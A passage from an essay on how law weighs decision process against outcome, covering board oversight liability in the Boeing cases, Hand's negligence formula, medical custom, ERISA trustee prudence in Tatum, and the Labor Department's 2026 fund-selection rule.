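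The shareholders had not identified any law that SolarWinds broke by having weak security. Without such a violation, deciding how much effort to put into keeping criminals out is an evaluation of business risk, "the quintessential board function", according to a passage that Zurn quotes. The SolarWinds judge added that no Delaware case had imposed oversight liability solely for failing to monitor business risk, though he could imagine an extreme case that might justify it.

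SolarWinds's board looks little more diligent than Blue Bell's. Both companies faced a danger critical to their business, and both boards went a long time without discussing it. SolarWinds did have committees, one of which had received a cybersecurity briefing. But Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, was subject to food-safety law, while no statute governed how SolarWinds protected its software.

The distinction between business risk and legal risk is harder to apply than the 2023 ruling's phrase suggests. In a regulated industry, most safety hazards involve both. An inexperienced factory worker is a business risk, but he also creates a legal risk if he skips an inspection that the law requires. The line also depends on what legislators have chosen to regulate, not on how much harm a hazard could do, so courts will review a board's oversight of a dangerous new technology least closely before anyone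 has written rules for it.

The liability of the board that declined the $8 million safeguard would depend largely on whether a regulation required the safeguard. If one did, and the directors knew this, they could not defend themselves by showing that the safeguard cost more than the expected loss or the likely fine. If none did, the accident was a business risk, and the staff memo would be evidence that the company's reporting system worked. A later memo that raised the estimate to 5% would probably not be a red flag either. Delaware judges accept that a red flag can warn of a coming "corporate trauma" as well as of illegality, but a memo about a danger that will probably never materialize would be hard to describe as a clear signal of trauma.

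### Reading the board's papers before suing

Shareholders need detailed facts before they can demand evidence, a problem Chief Judge Cooke called a "Catch-22" in *Auerbach*. Section 220 of Delaware's corporation statute partly solves it by letting a shareholder inspect company records for a proper purpose, such as investigating suspected wrongdoing. Boeing's shareholders obtained more than 44,100 documents, totaling over 630,000 pages, before they filed their complaint over the 737 MAX crashes.

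Shareholders usually get nothing beyond their section 220 papers until the court has decided the motion. In the later Boeing case, shareholders asked for documents that the company had already handed over in a federal suit, and the court refused (Montgomery, *Boeing Wins Discovery Stay In Chancery Derivative Suit*, June 2025). The judge held that they had to rely on their section 220 papers alone at that stage, according to Today's General Counsel's *Delaware Court Blocks Discovery to Support Demand Futility in Boeing Suit* (2025).

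If the papers a company hands over contain no trace of a discussion, a judge may infer that none took place, because a company under suspicion has every reason to produce anything that makes its directors look diligent. Zurn applied this reasoning to Boeing in 2021, writing that if helpful information was absent from the documents, it was reasonable to infer that it did not exist.

Directors who question a memo's author for an hour but record only one line in the minutes will look as if they approved it without asking questions. They could correct that impression at trial, as Disney's directors did, but by then they would have lost their best chance to end the case cheaply.

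The same papers can also defeat a complaint. When a complaint quotes from them, the judge does not have to accept the shareholder's version as true. She may read the originals, which the directors' lawyers will supply, to see whether the quotations are fair. Boeing's lawyers submitted 88 exhibits in the first case, and Zurn found that they supported the shareholders. In the second case, the exhibits helped the directors win.

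In March 2025 Delaware's legislature narrowed what shareholders can inspect. The old statute did not define a company's books and records, and courts sometimes ordered companies to produce emails, especially where directors had conducted business informally and kept poor minutes. The amended section lists the documents a shareholder can normally obtain. The most useful for an oversight claim are the minutes of board and committee meetings, records of any action the board or its committees took, and the materials directors received in connection with those actions. The list also includes the charter and bylaws, recent financial statements and communications to shareholders, and the questionnaires directors complete about their independence.

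Ordinary emails and internal management reports are not on the list. A shareholder who wants them must show a compelling need and prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that the particular records are necessary and essential to the inquiry. Companies that keep no minutes get less protection, because a court can order them to produce their functional equivalent, which might well be emails.

Formal board materials have become especially important as a result, according to Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026). The law firm Cooley, quoted in Today's General Counsel, recommends comprehensive and accurate records partly because they make a company less likely to have to hand over emails and texts. Good minutes now supply most of what a judge will read about the board and help keep less guarded documents out of the case. This favors directors, since lawyers usually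 review minutes before the board approves them but don't review emails between colleagues.

### Boeing after the two crashes

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, a software system called MCAS repeatedly forced the plane's nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. Shareholders brought an oversight claim against Boeing's directors, and Vice Chancellor Zurn allowed it to go ahead in September 2021. The parties settled before trial, so the facts in her ruling are allegations, though many came from Boeing's own papers.

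From 2011 until August 2019 the board had five standing committees, none responsible for aircraft safety. The Audit Committee handled risk in general but focused on finance, and never discussed the safety of the 737 MAX during the plane's development. Employees could take safety concerns to an internal review board, but that body had no link to the directors. Three people who attended the August 2011 meeting where the board approved the plane said that no director asked whether fitting larger engines to an old design would affect safety. A former director said that the board "doesn't have any tools to oversee" safety.

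Boeing's lawyers replied that the board had regularly discussed safety as part of its strategy. They pointed to slides that described safety as an "enduring value", to factory visits and to updates on the plane's certification by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Zurn found that the directors had followed the certification to track production schedules and revenue. Passing references to safety in presentations about output did not amount to a system for monitoring safety, and neither did the company's compliance with FAA rules.

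The shareholders also argued that the board had ignored the first crash as a red flag. The chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, waited a week before emailing the directors about it and assured them that the fleet was safe. On November 12 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Boeing had withheld information about the new system from pilots and airlines. The directors first discussed the crash together on November 23, on an optional call with no minutes. At their regular meeting in December they allotted five minutes to a legal memo that covered the crash among other matters, and another five to a list of eight items that included delays in delivering the plane. In February 2019, two weeks before the second crash, they formally decided to postpone any investigation until regulators had finished theirs.

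That February decision is in an addendum to the minutes, so the board could prove that it had considered the question, but that proof did not help the directors. The judge held that they had treated the crash as a public relations problem and a litigation risk, and had accepted Muilenburg's assurances without checking them against newspaper reports.

The shareholders had unusually direct evidence of what the directors knew. Five days after the second crash, director Arthur Collins emailed a fellow director, David Calhoun, suggesting that the board devote a whole meeting to quality. He recalled that at the medical device company Medtronic, where both men had been directors, every board meeting began with product quality and safety. Calhoun later told newspapers that Boeing's board had met very quickly after the first crash and considered grounding the plane, neither of which was true. Zurn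 concluded from such evidence that the directors knew what they should have been doing.

Under the 2025 amendments, a shareholder might never see Collins's email, which was neither a minute nor material that the board received in connection with an action. The complaint might have survived without it, because Zurn also thought the gaps in the board's papers were enough to infer bad faith. But in a closer case, the lack of such an email would seriously weaken a shareholder's complaint.

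Boeing received $237.5 million under the settlement, which the court approved in March 2022. The board had created an Aerospace Safety Committee in August 2019, and the company agreed to report extensively to that committee and to the full board. It also agreed to have at least three directors with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety, and to appoint different people as chair and chief executive.

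### Boeing after the door plug

On January 5, 2024, a door plug, a panel covering an unused exit, blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 at about 15,000 feet. Seven passengers and a crew member had minor injuries, and the plane landed safely. Workers at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, had removed four bolts to open the plug so that defective rivets nearby could be replaced. They closed it without reinstalling the bolts, having a quality inspection done, or recording that they had removed the bolts. An FAA audit later identified 97 alleged instances of noncompliance.

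Shareholders sued again, and the case went to the same judge, who had since joined the Supreme Court but sat in the Court of Chancery to hear it. This time, the board's papers showed that directors had discussed aircraft safety at every board meeting. The Aerospace Safety Committee, made up of independent directors with relevant expertise, had met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024, though that count includes three meetings in the week after the blowout. The shareholders could not plausibly claim that Boeing had no reporting system, so they argued that the system had produced dozens of red flags. Their complaint spent 95 pages on these red flags, quoting one routine report after another.

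Zurn dismissed the case in August 2026. She thought the shareholders' theory would turn thorough reporting from "a best practice into evidence of disloyalty", and she agreed with Boeing's lawyers that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is". A red flag has to point to misconduct similar to what later caused the harm. Many of the warnings concerned business risk, such as a new and inexperienced workforce or defective supplier parts that needed repair. Other reports described legal or safety problems with no established connection to the blowout, including debris left inside aircraft and poor control of tools.

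The reports about sign-offs were more troubling. Factory workers "stamp" each required step to certify that it is done, and Boeing relies on these records to show that a plane is airworthy. In 2022 managers told the directors that false or mistaken stamping was a compliance risk, and described an analysis of its causes, new mandatory training and simpler instructions. In 2023 they told the directors that the rate of noncompliance had stayed steady since 2021 and that their efforts had "not yet show[n] meaningful improvement". They attributed much of the problem to employees' confusion about procedures, and said they had increased training and communication.

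Zurn did not regard this as a red flag. In her view, the directors had learned of an ongoing risk that management was "iteratively addressing", and nothing in the reports showed that the board needed to act. Her conclusion is defensible under a bad faith standard, since directors who support a genuine attempt to fix a problem are not ignoring it, even if the attempt fails.

It is still the least convincing part of the ruling. Stamping is a legal compliance matter, on which courts are supposed to defer less, and the directors knew that two years of work had achieved little. Managers also wrote the reports, so by describing the problem as one they were handling, they helped determine whether the board had to treat it as a warning. In 2021 the same judge had criticized the board for accepting management's assurances. The best defense of the ruling is that Muilenburg's assurances had been one-sided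 and at times false, while the 2023 report gave the directors bad news along with the plan.

The reports closest to the actual cause of the accident were about removal records, which workers must create when they take parts off a plane. The shareholders alleged that the board had received red flags about missing records. The compliance reports for 2022 and 2023 mentioned letters of investigation and formal notices from the FAA, but the shareholders could not show that anyone had told the directors what the letters and notices were about. Zurn therefore held that the board had not received this red flag.

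A gap in the papers had opposite effects in the two cases. In 2021 it counted against the directors because it suggested that the board had no reporting system. By 2026 Boeing plainly had one, so a gap protected the directors by suggesting only that they did not know about a particular problem. A board with a good reporting structure therefore has little legal reason to ask what a regulator's letter is about, unless its failure to ask becomes so blatant that a court would call it deliberate.

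The shareholders also compared the case to Massey Energy, claiming that the board had approved production targets it knew Boeing could not meet safely and lawfully. The papers contradicted this claim. In April 2022 managers planned to reach 38 planes a month by the end of the year. In December they presented staffing, quality, supplies and factory conditions as risks to that plan, and moved the target to the middle of 2023. A board that put production above safety and the law would have been unlikely to accept that delay.

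Based on the ruling, Debevoise recommends recording each risk along with its diagnosis, the person responsible for it and the response. Nelles, Traps and Engebretson-Schooley, in *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability*, likewise stress the value of detailed papers in defending against an oversight claim. Their firm represented Boeing and its directors, so they are hardly neutral, but the opinion supports them on this point.

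### The limits of Boeing's victory

In the 2026 ruling, the judge decided only that the complaint failed to show that most of Boeing's board faced a substantial likelihood of liability. No witness testified, and the ruling did not establish that the directors had overseen safety well. She dismissed the case with prejudice, so the shareholders cannot simply file an improved complaint. AirlineGeeks' *Court Throws Out Lawsuit Over 737 MAX Door Plug Blowout* reported that it was not immediately clear whether they could appeal, and no appeal was publicly known by early December 2026.

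In December 2024 a federal judge in Virginia dismissed the oversight claims in a separate derivative suit, because Delaware was the better place for them, but let the claims about misleading statements to investors continue. Zurn did not think this helped the shareholders in Delaware, since making misleading statements about oversight is a different wrong from failing to oversee, and the federal order gave no detailed reasons. In a related class action, investors accused Boeing of overstating its commitment to safety. An appeals court ruled in July 2026 that they could not sue as a group, because they had offered no suitable method of calculating damages for everyone, according to Reuters' *US appeals court decertifies Boeing class action stemming from MAX 9 blowout* (2026). The court sent the case back to the trial judge.

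Yim and colleagues see the 2026 ruling as a return to a narrower view of oversight liability. They contrast it with a 2025 case about Regions Bank, whose directors learned of illegal practices and took about a year and a half to end them. The court let that claim continue because it could infer that the directors had delayed deliberately, to give the bank time to replace the revenue it would lose. Boeing's board had made no comparable choice. Neither board ignored its company's problem, so the cases differ mainly in why the problems lasted. Directors can fix a problem slowly and still act in good faith, unless they decide to keep breaking the law while it remains profitable.

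Yim and colleagues also mention that the door-plug accident caused only minor injuries. This should be irrelevant to what the directors knew beforehand. But the anaesthesiologists in Eisenberg's example judged the same care differently when the patient's injury was permanent, and the severity of an injury may influence judges too.

### A committee that hardly met

An audit committee and an outside auditor do not always satisfy the board's duty of oversight, as the directors of Kandi Technologies learned in *Hughes v. Hu* (2020). Kandi, which made electric vehicles and parts in China, had both, along with a chief financial officer and an internal audit department. In 2014 it disclosed weaknesses in its financial controls, including those over dealings with related companies and people, and promised to correct them. In 2017 it announced that investors could not rely on its last three years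 of accounts.

The shareholder who sued had used section 220 to obtain the committee's papers, which showed that it typically met only once a year, when securities rules required it to, and never for more than an hour. Kandi had confirmed that it had no other relevant documents, apart from any that were privileged. The judge inferred that the committee had done little beyond what its minutes recorded, and that the directors had left the monitoring to the managers they were supposed to monitor. He refused to dismiss the claim.

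*Hughes* and the 2026 Boeing ruling are consistent, because Boeing's safety committee met far more often than Kandi's directors did and received detailed reports from several sources. Delaware's courts have set no minimum number of meetings or hours for the wide range of cases between the two. Kandi's directors also had less excuse than most, because they had told investors in 2014 that their controls were weak. Their minutes made the neglect easy to see, since a judge can count meetings and add up the time. A judge would find it much harder to tell from minutes whether directors who met every month asked any difficult questions.

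## Reasonable care in negligence and trustee law

The business judgment rule does not protect the company from lawsuits by people who live near the plant. If the accident injures them, they can sue for negligence. They have to show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused their injuries, but not that anyone acted in bad faith. In the United States, a jury usually decides the questions of care and causation.

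An English court held in *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837) that honest deliberation is not enough to avoid liability for negligence. A farmer built a haystack near a neighbor's cottages, and for five weeks people warned him that it might catch fire. He said he would "chance it", though he cut a vent through the hay. The haystack caught fire and burned down the cottages. His lawyers argued that he had acted to the best of his judgment. The judges replied that a standard based on each person's own judgment would be "as variable as the length of the foot of each individual", and they held him to the caution of an ordinary prudent person.

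A record of deliberation is therefore evidence in a negligence case, but it does not rule out liability. The company can use the staff memo to show what its engineers believed and that somebody had looked into the risk. Jurors may find that persuasive, but they can still decide that a careful company would have installed the safeguard.

### Weighing a precaution

The best-known test for whether a precaution was worth taking comes from a case about a sunken barge. On January 4, 1944, the *Anna C* lay at a Manhattan pier, loaded with flour, with five other barges tied up outside her. Two men from a tug adjusted her ropes so the tug could move another barge nearby. The tug had backed about 75 feet away when all six barges broke loose. The *Anna C* drifted into a tanker, whose propeller broke a hole in her hull. Tugs with pumps came to help and could have kept her afloat, but nobody knew she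 was leaking. The bargee, the man employed to look after her, had gone ashore 21 hours earlier.

Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly to blame for the sinking. In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), he wrote that there could be no general rule about when a barge needs someone on board, because the owner's duty depends on three variables. They are the probability that the barge will break loose (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who leaves out a precaution is liable if

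B < P × L.

Hand applied the formula without numbers. He considered the risk high because wartime crews were constantly moving barges in and out of a crowded harbor during short January days. But he accepted that a barge must not be "the bargee's prison" and that the man had to go ashore sometimes. He concluded that the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours in daylight, unless the bargee had a good excuse for being away. This bargee had made up a story to explain his absence, which Hand took as evidence that he had no excuse. The owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

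The safeguard's price (B) is $8 million, and the potential loss (L) is $300 million. If the probability of loss (P) is 2%, as the memo estimated, P × L is $6 million. That is less than the price, so declining the safeguard looks reasonable. But a careful review would have found a probability of 5%, which raises P × L to $15 million and makes declining look negligent.

The jury has to choose between these figures, and the memo does not bind the jurors. The right probability is the one a reasonably careful company would have used at the time, which may differ from both what this company believed and what everyone knows after the accident. The neighbors can call an engineer to testify about how companies normally make such estimates and what a proper review would have found. If the jurors believe the engineer, the memo shows only that the company was sincere, as the farmer was. If a careful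 review would also have produced 2%, the company should win even though the accident happened.

Hand's arithmetic can also show whether the company should have checked the estimate. Suppose that careful reviews in this industry confirm four out of five quick estimates of 2% and raise the fifth to 5%. Before a review, the best estimate of the risk is then 2.6%, and the expected loss is $7.8 million. A company that could not learn more could reasonably decline to buy the $8 million safeguard. But a review has a one-in-five chance of uncovering the 5% risk, in which case the safeguard saves $7 million on average. The review is therefore worth up to $1.4 million. If it costs $200,000, it is careless not to order one.

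Small changes in the assumptions can change the answer. A safeguard that only halved the 5% risk would prevent an expected loss of $7.5 million, so Hand's test would not require it at a price of $8 million. The answer also depends on whose losses count. Negligence law counts the neighbors' injuries in full, but a board that thinks only of shareholders might include just the part of the $300 million that it expects the company to pay. If that part were $100 million, a 5% risk would cost the company $5 million on average, and the board would decline the safeguard.

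Judges seldom give jurors the formula. They usually tell jurors to consider what a reasonably careful person would have done, and jurors may weigh the evidence differently than an economist would. The formula is more useful for explaining why an omission was careless than for predicting a verdict.

On the same facts, the neighbors could win a very large judgment against the company, but the business judgment rule would probably prevent the shareholders, who would ultimately pay for it, from recovering the money from the directors.

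### What other companies do

The company might also defend itself by showing that no similar plant had the safeguard. Custom is evidence of reasonable care because people who do a job every day usually know which precautions are worth the trouble. But it does not settle the matter, as Hand had explained in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), fifteen years before the barge case.

In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. The government had broadcast forecasts of the storm by radio, but neither tug had a working receiver. Judge Learned Hand found that captains who heard the forecasts would have taken shelter. Most tug owners did not supply receivers, although suitable ones were cheap and fairly reliable. Hand still held the tugs liable. He wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and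 that courts must in the end decide what care requires. Some precautions, he added, are so important that "their universal disregard will not excuse their omission."

Hand still gave custom some weight. In the barge case he left open whether a bargee had to stay aboard at night, and wrote that if the harbor's custom was to let bargees leave at night, custom should decide the question. He also cited an 1843 ruling against the owners of a schooner that broke loose in Provincetown Harbor with nobody on board, even though it was the custom there to leave ships unattended.

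Falling below industry custom tends to hurt a company more than following it helps. Courts generally treat a failure to follow an industry's safety standards and customs as strong evidence of negligence, according to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024). If most comparable plants have the safeguard, the neighbors can argue that its value was obvious to other companies. If no plant has it, the company's position is better, but the neighbors can still argue that the whole industry lagged, as the tug owners did.

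That reply should be more persuasive when the victims are strangers. Customers can demand safer products or take their business elsewhere, so a custom may partly reflect what they were willing to pay for. People living near a plant have no such influence over the industry's custom, so it may show only that every company found it cheaper to leave the risk with them.

### Doctors and their peers

English law has given much more weight to custom when the defendant is a doctor. In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a psychiatric patient broke his hips during electroconvulsive therapy. His doctors had not given him a muscle relaxant or held him down. Some doctors routinely used relaxants, while others avoided them because the drugs carried a small risk of death. The judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that "a responsible body of medical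 men" accepts as proper, even if other doctors disagree. The jury found for the hospital.

This standard protects a doctor who never thought about the choice, as long as enough respectable colleagues would have made it too. Long deliberation does not count in favor of a doctor whose choice no responsible colleague would support. The doctor's notes may help establish what happened, but the defense depends on the profession's opinion of the choice.

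*Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997) limited that deference. A two-year-old boy in hospital with breathing trouble had two severe episodes. A nurse called the senior doctor, who did not come, and the boy later had a cardiac arrest and suffered brain damage. The hospital admitted that the doctor should have come, but she testified that even if she had, she would not have put a tube into his airway, the one step that would have saved him. The court accepted this, so it had to decide whether leaving out the tube would itself have been negligent. Five experts for the family said that any competent doctor would have used one, and three for the hospital disagreed.

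The House of Lords, then the United Kingdom's highest court, ruled for the hospital. But Lord Browne-Wilkinson wrote that a judge need not accept expert opinion merely because distinguished doctors hold it. The experts must have weighed the risks against the benefits and reached a defensible conclusion. In a rare case, a judge may reject an opinion that is not "capable of withstanding logical analysis". English judges therefore examine the reasoning of the experts who defend a medical practice, which need not be the doctor's own reasoning.

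American courts also tend to defer to medical custom, but the Supreme Court of Washington State refused to in *Helling v. Carey* (1974). Two eye doctors had not tested a young patient for glaucoma, and she lost much of her sight. Their colleagues did not routinely test people under 40, because only about one in 25,000 had the disease. The court cited *The T.J. Hooper* and held the doctors negligent as a matter of law, since the test was simple, inexpensive and harmless. Under Hand's formula, a one-in-25,000 chance of a $1 million injury justifies spending up to $40 to prevent it. A full calculation would also include the cost of false alarms and follow-up tests, which the court did not consider in detail.

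### Duties to test, train and warn

Sometimes the conduct a court must judge is itself a process. A manufacturer may have a duty to test its product, a landlord to inspect a staircase, and an employer to train the people who operate dangerous machines. Such a defendant cannot answer that its decision was reasonable given what it knew, because the complaint is that it should have found out more.

In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a federal appeals court upheld a verdict against asbestos insulation manufacturers for failing to warn a man who developed fatal lung disease after working with asbestos insulation for more than thirty years. The court held the manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert in their field, which meant they had to keep up with scientific research and test their products. The evidence suggested that none of them had ever tested how its insulation affected the workers who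 installed it.

A company that has done this work benefits from being able to prove it. Test results, inspection sheets and training logs are more useful than board minutes because they record the precautions themselves. But a signed inspection sheet proves little if workers sign for steps they have not carried out, a problem that Boeing's managers reported to its board. A record showing that the company actually knew of a danger can also help the injured person, especially one who seeks punitive damages.

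Even a clear failure to investigate leads to damages only if it caused the harm. If a proper review of the safeguard would have confirmed the 2%, the company would have declined the safeguard anyway, and its failure to order a review did not cause the accident. The neighbors have to persuade the jury that the review would have found something close to 5% and that a careful company would then have acted on that finding.

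Courts also consider written standards from outside the company. If a safety statute required a safeguard that the company omitted, a court would often treat the violation as powerful or even conclusive evidence of negligence, according to van der Merwe and colleagues. They add that following a regulation is usually necessary but not sufficient to show reasonable care, unless a legislature has provided otherwise. A company can meet every rule and still be negligent if it left out another precaution that was plainly worth its cost.

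In most American states, jurors can also hear evidence that a company broke its own safety manual. The breach does not prove negligence by itself, partly because a manual may set a higher standard than the law does, and courts do not want to discourage companies from doing that.

### Prudent trustees

Process matters much more in the law of trustees, who manage money for other people. The main American statute on private pensions, the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA), applies to anyone with control over a plan's money, including a committee of company managers. The statute's term for such a person is "fiduciary", but these people are trustees in the ordinary sense, even without that title.

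ERISA requires trustees to act with the care and skill of a prudent person "familiar with such matters". A trustee who knows nothing about an investment therefore has to learn about it or get competent help. Trustees must also act solely in the interest of the plan's members, and they are personally liable for losses that result from a breach. A plan's documents cannot excuse them from this liability the way an exculpation clause excuses directors.

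Courts judge a trustee's prudence mainly by what she investigated before the decision, rather than by how the investment turned out. The Department of Labor's *Fiduciary Duties in Selecting Designated Investment Alternatives* (2026) collects such rulings from across the country, including one holding that the duty requires "prudence, not prescience". A 1979 regulation requires the trustee to have given appropriate consideration to the facts she knew or should have known were relevant, and then to have "acted accordingly".

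The consideration a trustee gives an investment has to suit that investment. In 1996, the Department of Labor advised trustees to understand the market risks of derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on another asset or price, before buying them. Trustees had to work out how to measure those risks and, where appropriate, simulate how the plan's portfolio would perform under different market conditions. A trustee who simply accepted a salesman's estimate would not meet this standard.

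Records made at the time of a decision are therefore valuable. ERISA claims usually depend on how the trustee made the decision and what she documented when she made it, according to *DOL Proposes Safe Harbor for Selecting Retirement Plan Investment Options* (2026), a client note from the law firm Smith, Gambrell & Russell.

### Choosing well by luck

A trustee may investigate nothing and still choose an investment that a prudent person would have chosen. In a separate opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Fink v. National Savings & Trust Co.* (1985), Antonin Scalia, then an appeals court judge, distinguished the duty to investigate from the duty to invest prudently. A trustee who fails to investigate has done wrong, and a court can remove him or perhaps make him return his fees. But Scalia knew of no case in which a trustee who had arrived at a prudent investment "through prayer, astrology or just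 blind luck" had to pay for its losses.

His reasoning follows the ordinary rule of causation. Suppose a trustee picks a fund from its name alone, and it is a cheap, diversified fund that any careful trustee might have bought. If the whole market then falls by a fifth, the plan's members lose money, but the trustee's failure to investigate did not cause the loss. Chancellor Allen first decided the Technicolor case in a similar way, but Delaware's Supreme Court then held that careless directors must prove their deal was fair.

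A prudent investment is harder to define when careful trustees would have disagreed about it. A court might require only that some careful trustee could have made the same choice, or it might require that a careful trustee probably would have. A lawsuit that lasted fifteen years centered on this difference.

### Would have, or could have

In 1999 RJR Nabisco separated its tobacco business, R.J. Reynolds, from its food business, Nabisco, because lawsuits over smoking were depressing the food company's share price. R.J. Reynolds employees had a 401(k) plan, a retirement account in which each employee chooses from a menu of funds. Two of those funds held only Nabisco stock. The plan's documents allowed employees to keep their existing investments in these funds but not to buy more.

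The Fourth Circuit's *Tatum v. RJR Pension Investment Committee* (2014) describes how a group of managers decided to remove the two funds entirely. The group had no authority under the plan to make the decision, and it spent thirty to sixty minutes on it. Its members thought that keeping the funds would add costs and complications, but did not discuss how large the costs would be or what the complications were. They considered waiting three months or a year before the sale until, as one testified, "everybody got very comfortable with six months". Nobody could explain why six months was the right period.

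Nabisco's share prices fell sharply after the separation, and managers met again in October 1999 to reconsider. They kept to their decision, largely because they feared that employees who had already sold their Nabisco shares would sue if the company reversed it. They also decided not to hire an outside adviser. The company then told employees in a letter that the law did not allow the plan to keep the funds, which the manager who drafted the letter knew was false.

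The company sold the shares on January 31, 2000. Two months later, the investor Carl Icahn made a takeover bid that set off an auction for Nabisco. By the end of the year, shares in the Nabisco holding company that had sold for $8.62 each were worth about $30. An employee whose shares sold for $10,000 in January had missed out on roughly $25,000. Richard Tatum, who had emailed two executives days before the sale asking them to stop it, sued on behalf of the plan's members.

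The trial judge held that the company had breached its duty by selling without a proper investigation, and that it therefore had to prove that the breach did not cause the loss. He still ruled for the company, because a prudent trustee "could have" made the same decision. In 2014 the Fourth Circuit agreed with him about the breach and the burden of proof, but held by two to one that he had used the wrong test. The company had to show that a prudent trustee "would have" made the same decision, meaning more likely than not.

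Suppose ten careful trustees each study the Nabisco funds, and four would sell at that time while six would hold. A careful trustee could have sold, but most would not have, so the company wins under the "could have" test and loses under the "would have" test. If six would sell and four would hold, it wins under both.

The law firm Steptoe's commentary *Coulda, Woulda, Shoulda* explains that the dissenting judge in 2014 thought it enough that a prudent trustee could have made the decision. This view has some merit because investment questions often have several reasonable answers, and under the majority's test a careless trustee may be liable for a decision that a careful one could have made without liability. Also, the lawyers and experts who construct the hypothetical careful trustee already know what happened to the price.

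The Department of Labor (2016) defended the majority's test in a later brief, arguing that trustees who breach their duties should not escape liability easily. This seems the better view if the purpose is to make trustees investigate. The law gives careful trustees a wide range of choice because they are expected to study the question first. If careless trustees had the same range, they would rarely be held liable for failing to investigate. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2015, but Burtner (2016) thought it might take up the question later because of the problems he saw in the majority's rules.

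The stricter test did not change the result. The same trial judge reconsidered the evidence and found that a prudent trustee who had studied the plan documents, the analysts' reports and the news would probably have sold at the same time and in the same way. The Fourth Circuit affirmed, again by two votes to one, in *Tatum v. RJR Pension Investment Committee* (2017). The trial judge had considered the shares' expected returns as well as the danger of holding so much in one company. Experts for both sides agreed that the sale would take six months to a year, which supported the company's timing even though the managers had never justified it. Judge Motz wrote both majority opinions. In 2014 she sent the case back without saying who should win. In 2017 she ruled for the company, joined by the judge who had dissented in 2014, and the judge who had previously joined her dissented.

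The company's managers had no good record of their reasons, so their lawyers had to supply reasons years later through expert witnesses. The lawyers succeeded, but a serious study in 1999 would probably have ended the case much sooner, because without a breach the company would not have had to prove what another trustee would have done. Other courts put less pressure on careless trustees. In a 2024 case about Home Depot's retirement plan, the Eleventh Circuit held that employees must prove that a breach caused their loss.

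### The Labor Department's list

On December 8, 2026, the Labor Department finalized a rule that protects trustees who follow a listed process when they choose funds for a 401(k) menu. Almazora (2026), in *DOL finalizes 401(k) rule easing path to private market investments*, reports that trustees should weigh performance, fees, liquidity, valuation, a performance benchmark and complexity. Trustees who do this, reach a reasonable conclusion and follow it will count as prudent. The rule is meant to make it easier to offer private equity, cryptocurrency funds and other alternative investments. It takes effect 65 days after publication in the Federal Register and is not retroactive.

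The March 2026 proposal had come closer to judging trustees by process alone. In it, the Department of Labor called ERISA "a law grounded in process" and wanted courts to presume that trustees who followed the steps had been prudent. Critics said that this would let trustees tick boxes. The final version drops the presumption, expressly requires a reasonable judgment and restores the 1979 requirement that trustees act in line with their analysis. The department also moved its detailed examples out of the rule's text after commenters warned that employees' lawyers would treat them as a checklist.

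These changes make it harder for trustees to protect themselves with a file of completed forms. A trustee whose study shows that a fund is too expensive cannot safely buy it just because the study covered all six factors. But under the rule, trustees' judgments "shall be entitled to deference", so an employee may struggle to challenge a weak analysis that looks complete. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce welcomed a "workable framework" for employers in *U.S. Chamber Lauds DOL Final Rule on Retirement Plan Investments* (2026). The Chamber had supported the tobacco company in Tatum's case.

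Courts may not defer to the department as much as it would like. Since a 2024 Supreme Court ruling, federal judges no longer have to accept an agency's reading of an unclear statute, so they can decide for themselves what ERISA requires. The department's rule also covers only the selection of funds, while the duty of prudence extends to monitoring funds already on the menu.

### The four boards under both standards

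The table applies both standards to the four combinations of process and decision. In the negligence case, the defendant is the company that owns the plant, and the true risk is 5%. In the trustee case, the trustee chooses a fund that later loses money.

| | Company sued for negligence | Pension trustee sued under ERISA |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound process, sound decision** | Not liable. It bought the safeguard, which prevents the accident. | Not liable. A prudent investment can lose money. |
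| **Sound process, poor decision** | Probably liable. The review proves that it knew the risk was 5% and that the safeguard was worth buying. | Liable if she ignored what her own study showed. Usually protected if the choice was one on which careful trustees could differ. |
| **Poor process, sound decision** | Not liable. It bought the safeguard for a weak reason, but nobody was hurt. | In breach for failing to investigate, but owes no damages if a prudent trustee would have chosen the same fund. In some courts she has to prove this herself. |
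| **Poor process, poor decision** | Probably liable, if the jury accepts that a careful review would have found the 5% risk. | Liable for the losses that her breach caused. |

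## Do these rules reward records whatever their quality?

Critics of these doctrines suspect that an organization can protect itself with paperwork and then decide exactly as it would have done anyway. Their charge rests on four premises:

1. Courts give credit for evidence that an organization followed a process.
2. Courts seldom examine how good the process was.
3. Organizations respond by producing such evidence.
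4. What they produce does little for their decisions.

The charge holds only if all four are true. If judges did examine quality, the surest way to earn credit would be to do the work well. It would hardly matter that organizations produced the paperwork for the lawyers if it also improved decisions.

Delaware law offers ample evidence that courts credit process. Boeing's directors won in 2026 largely because their records showed regular safety reports, and Justice Jacobs thought that a single spreadsheet could have spared Disney's directors a lawsuit over what they knew. It is harder to tell from famous cases whether judges look behind such records, because famous cases tend to be unusual. The best systematic evidence comes from employment discrimination law.

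### A thousand discrimination rulings

The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination by employers but did not specify which internal procedures they had to adopt. Many employers set up equal-opportunity offices, grievance procedures and written rules for discipline, and within a few decades these were standard. Sociologists call such measures symbolic compliance when they show attention to a legal duty without necessarily serving its purpose. An employer can adopt a grievance procedure sincerely and never learn that its staff are afraid to use it.

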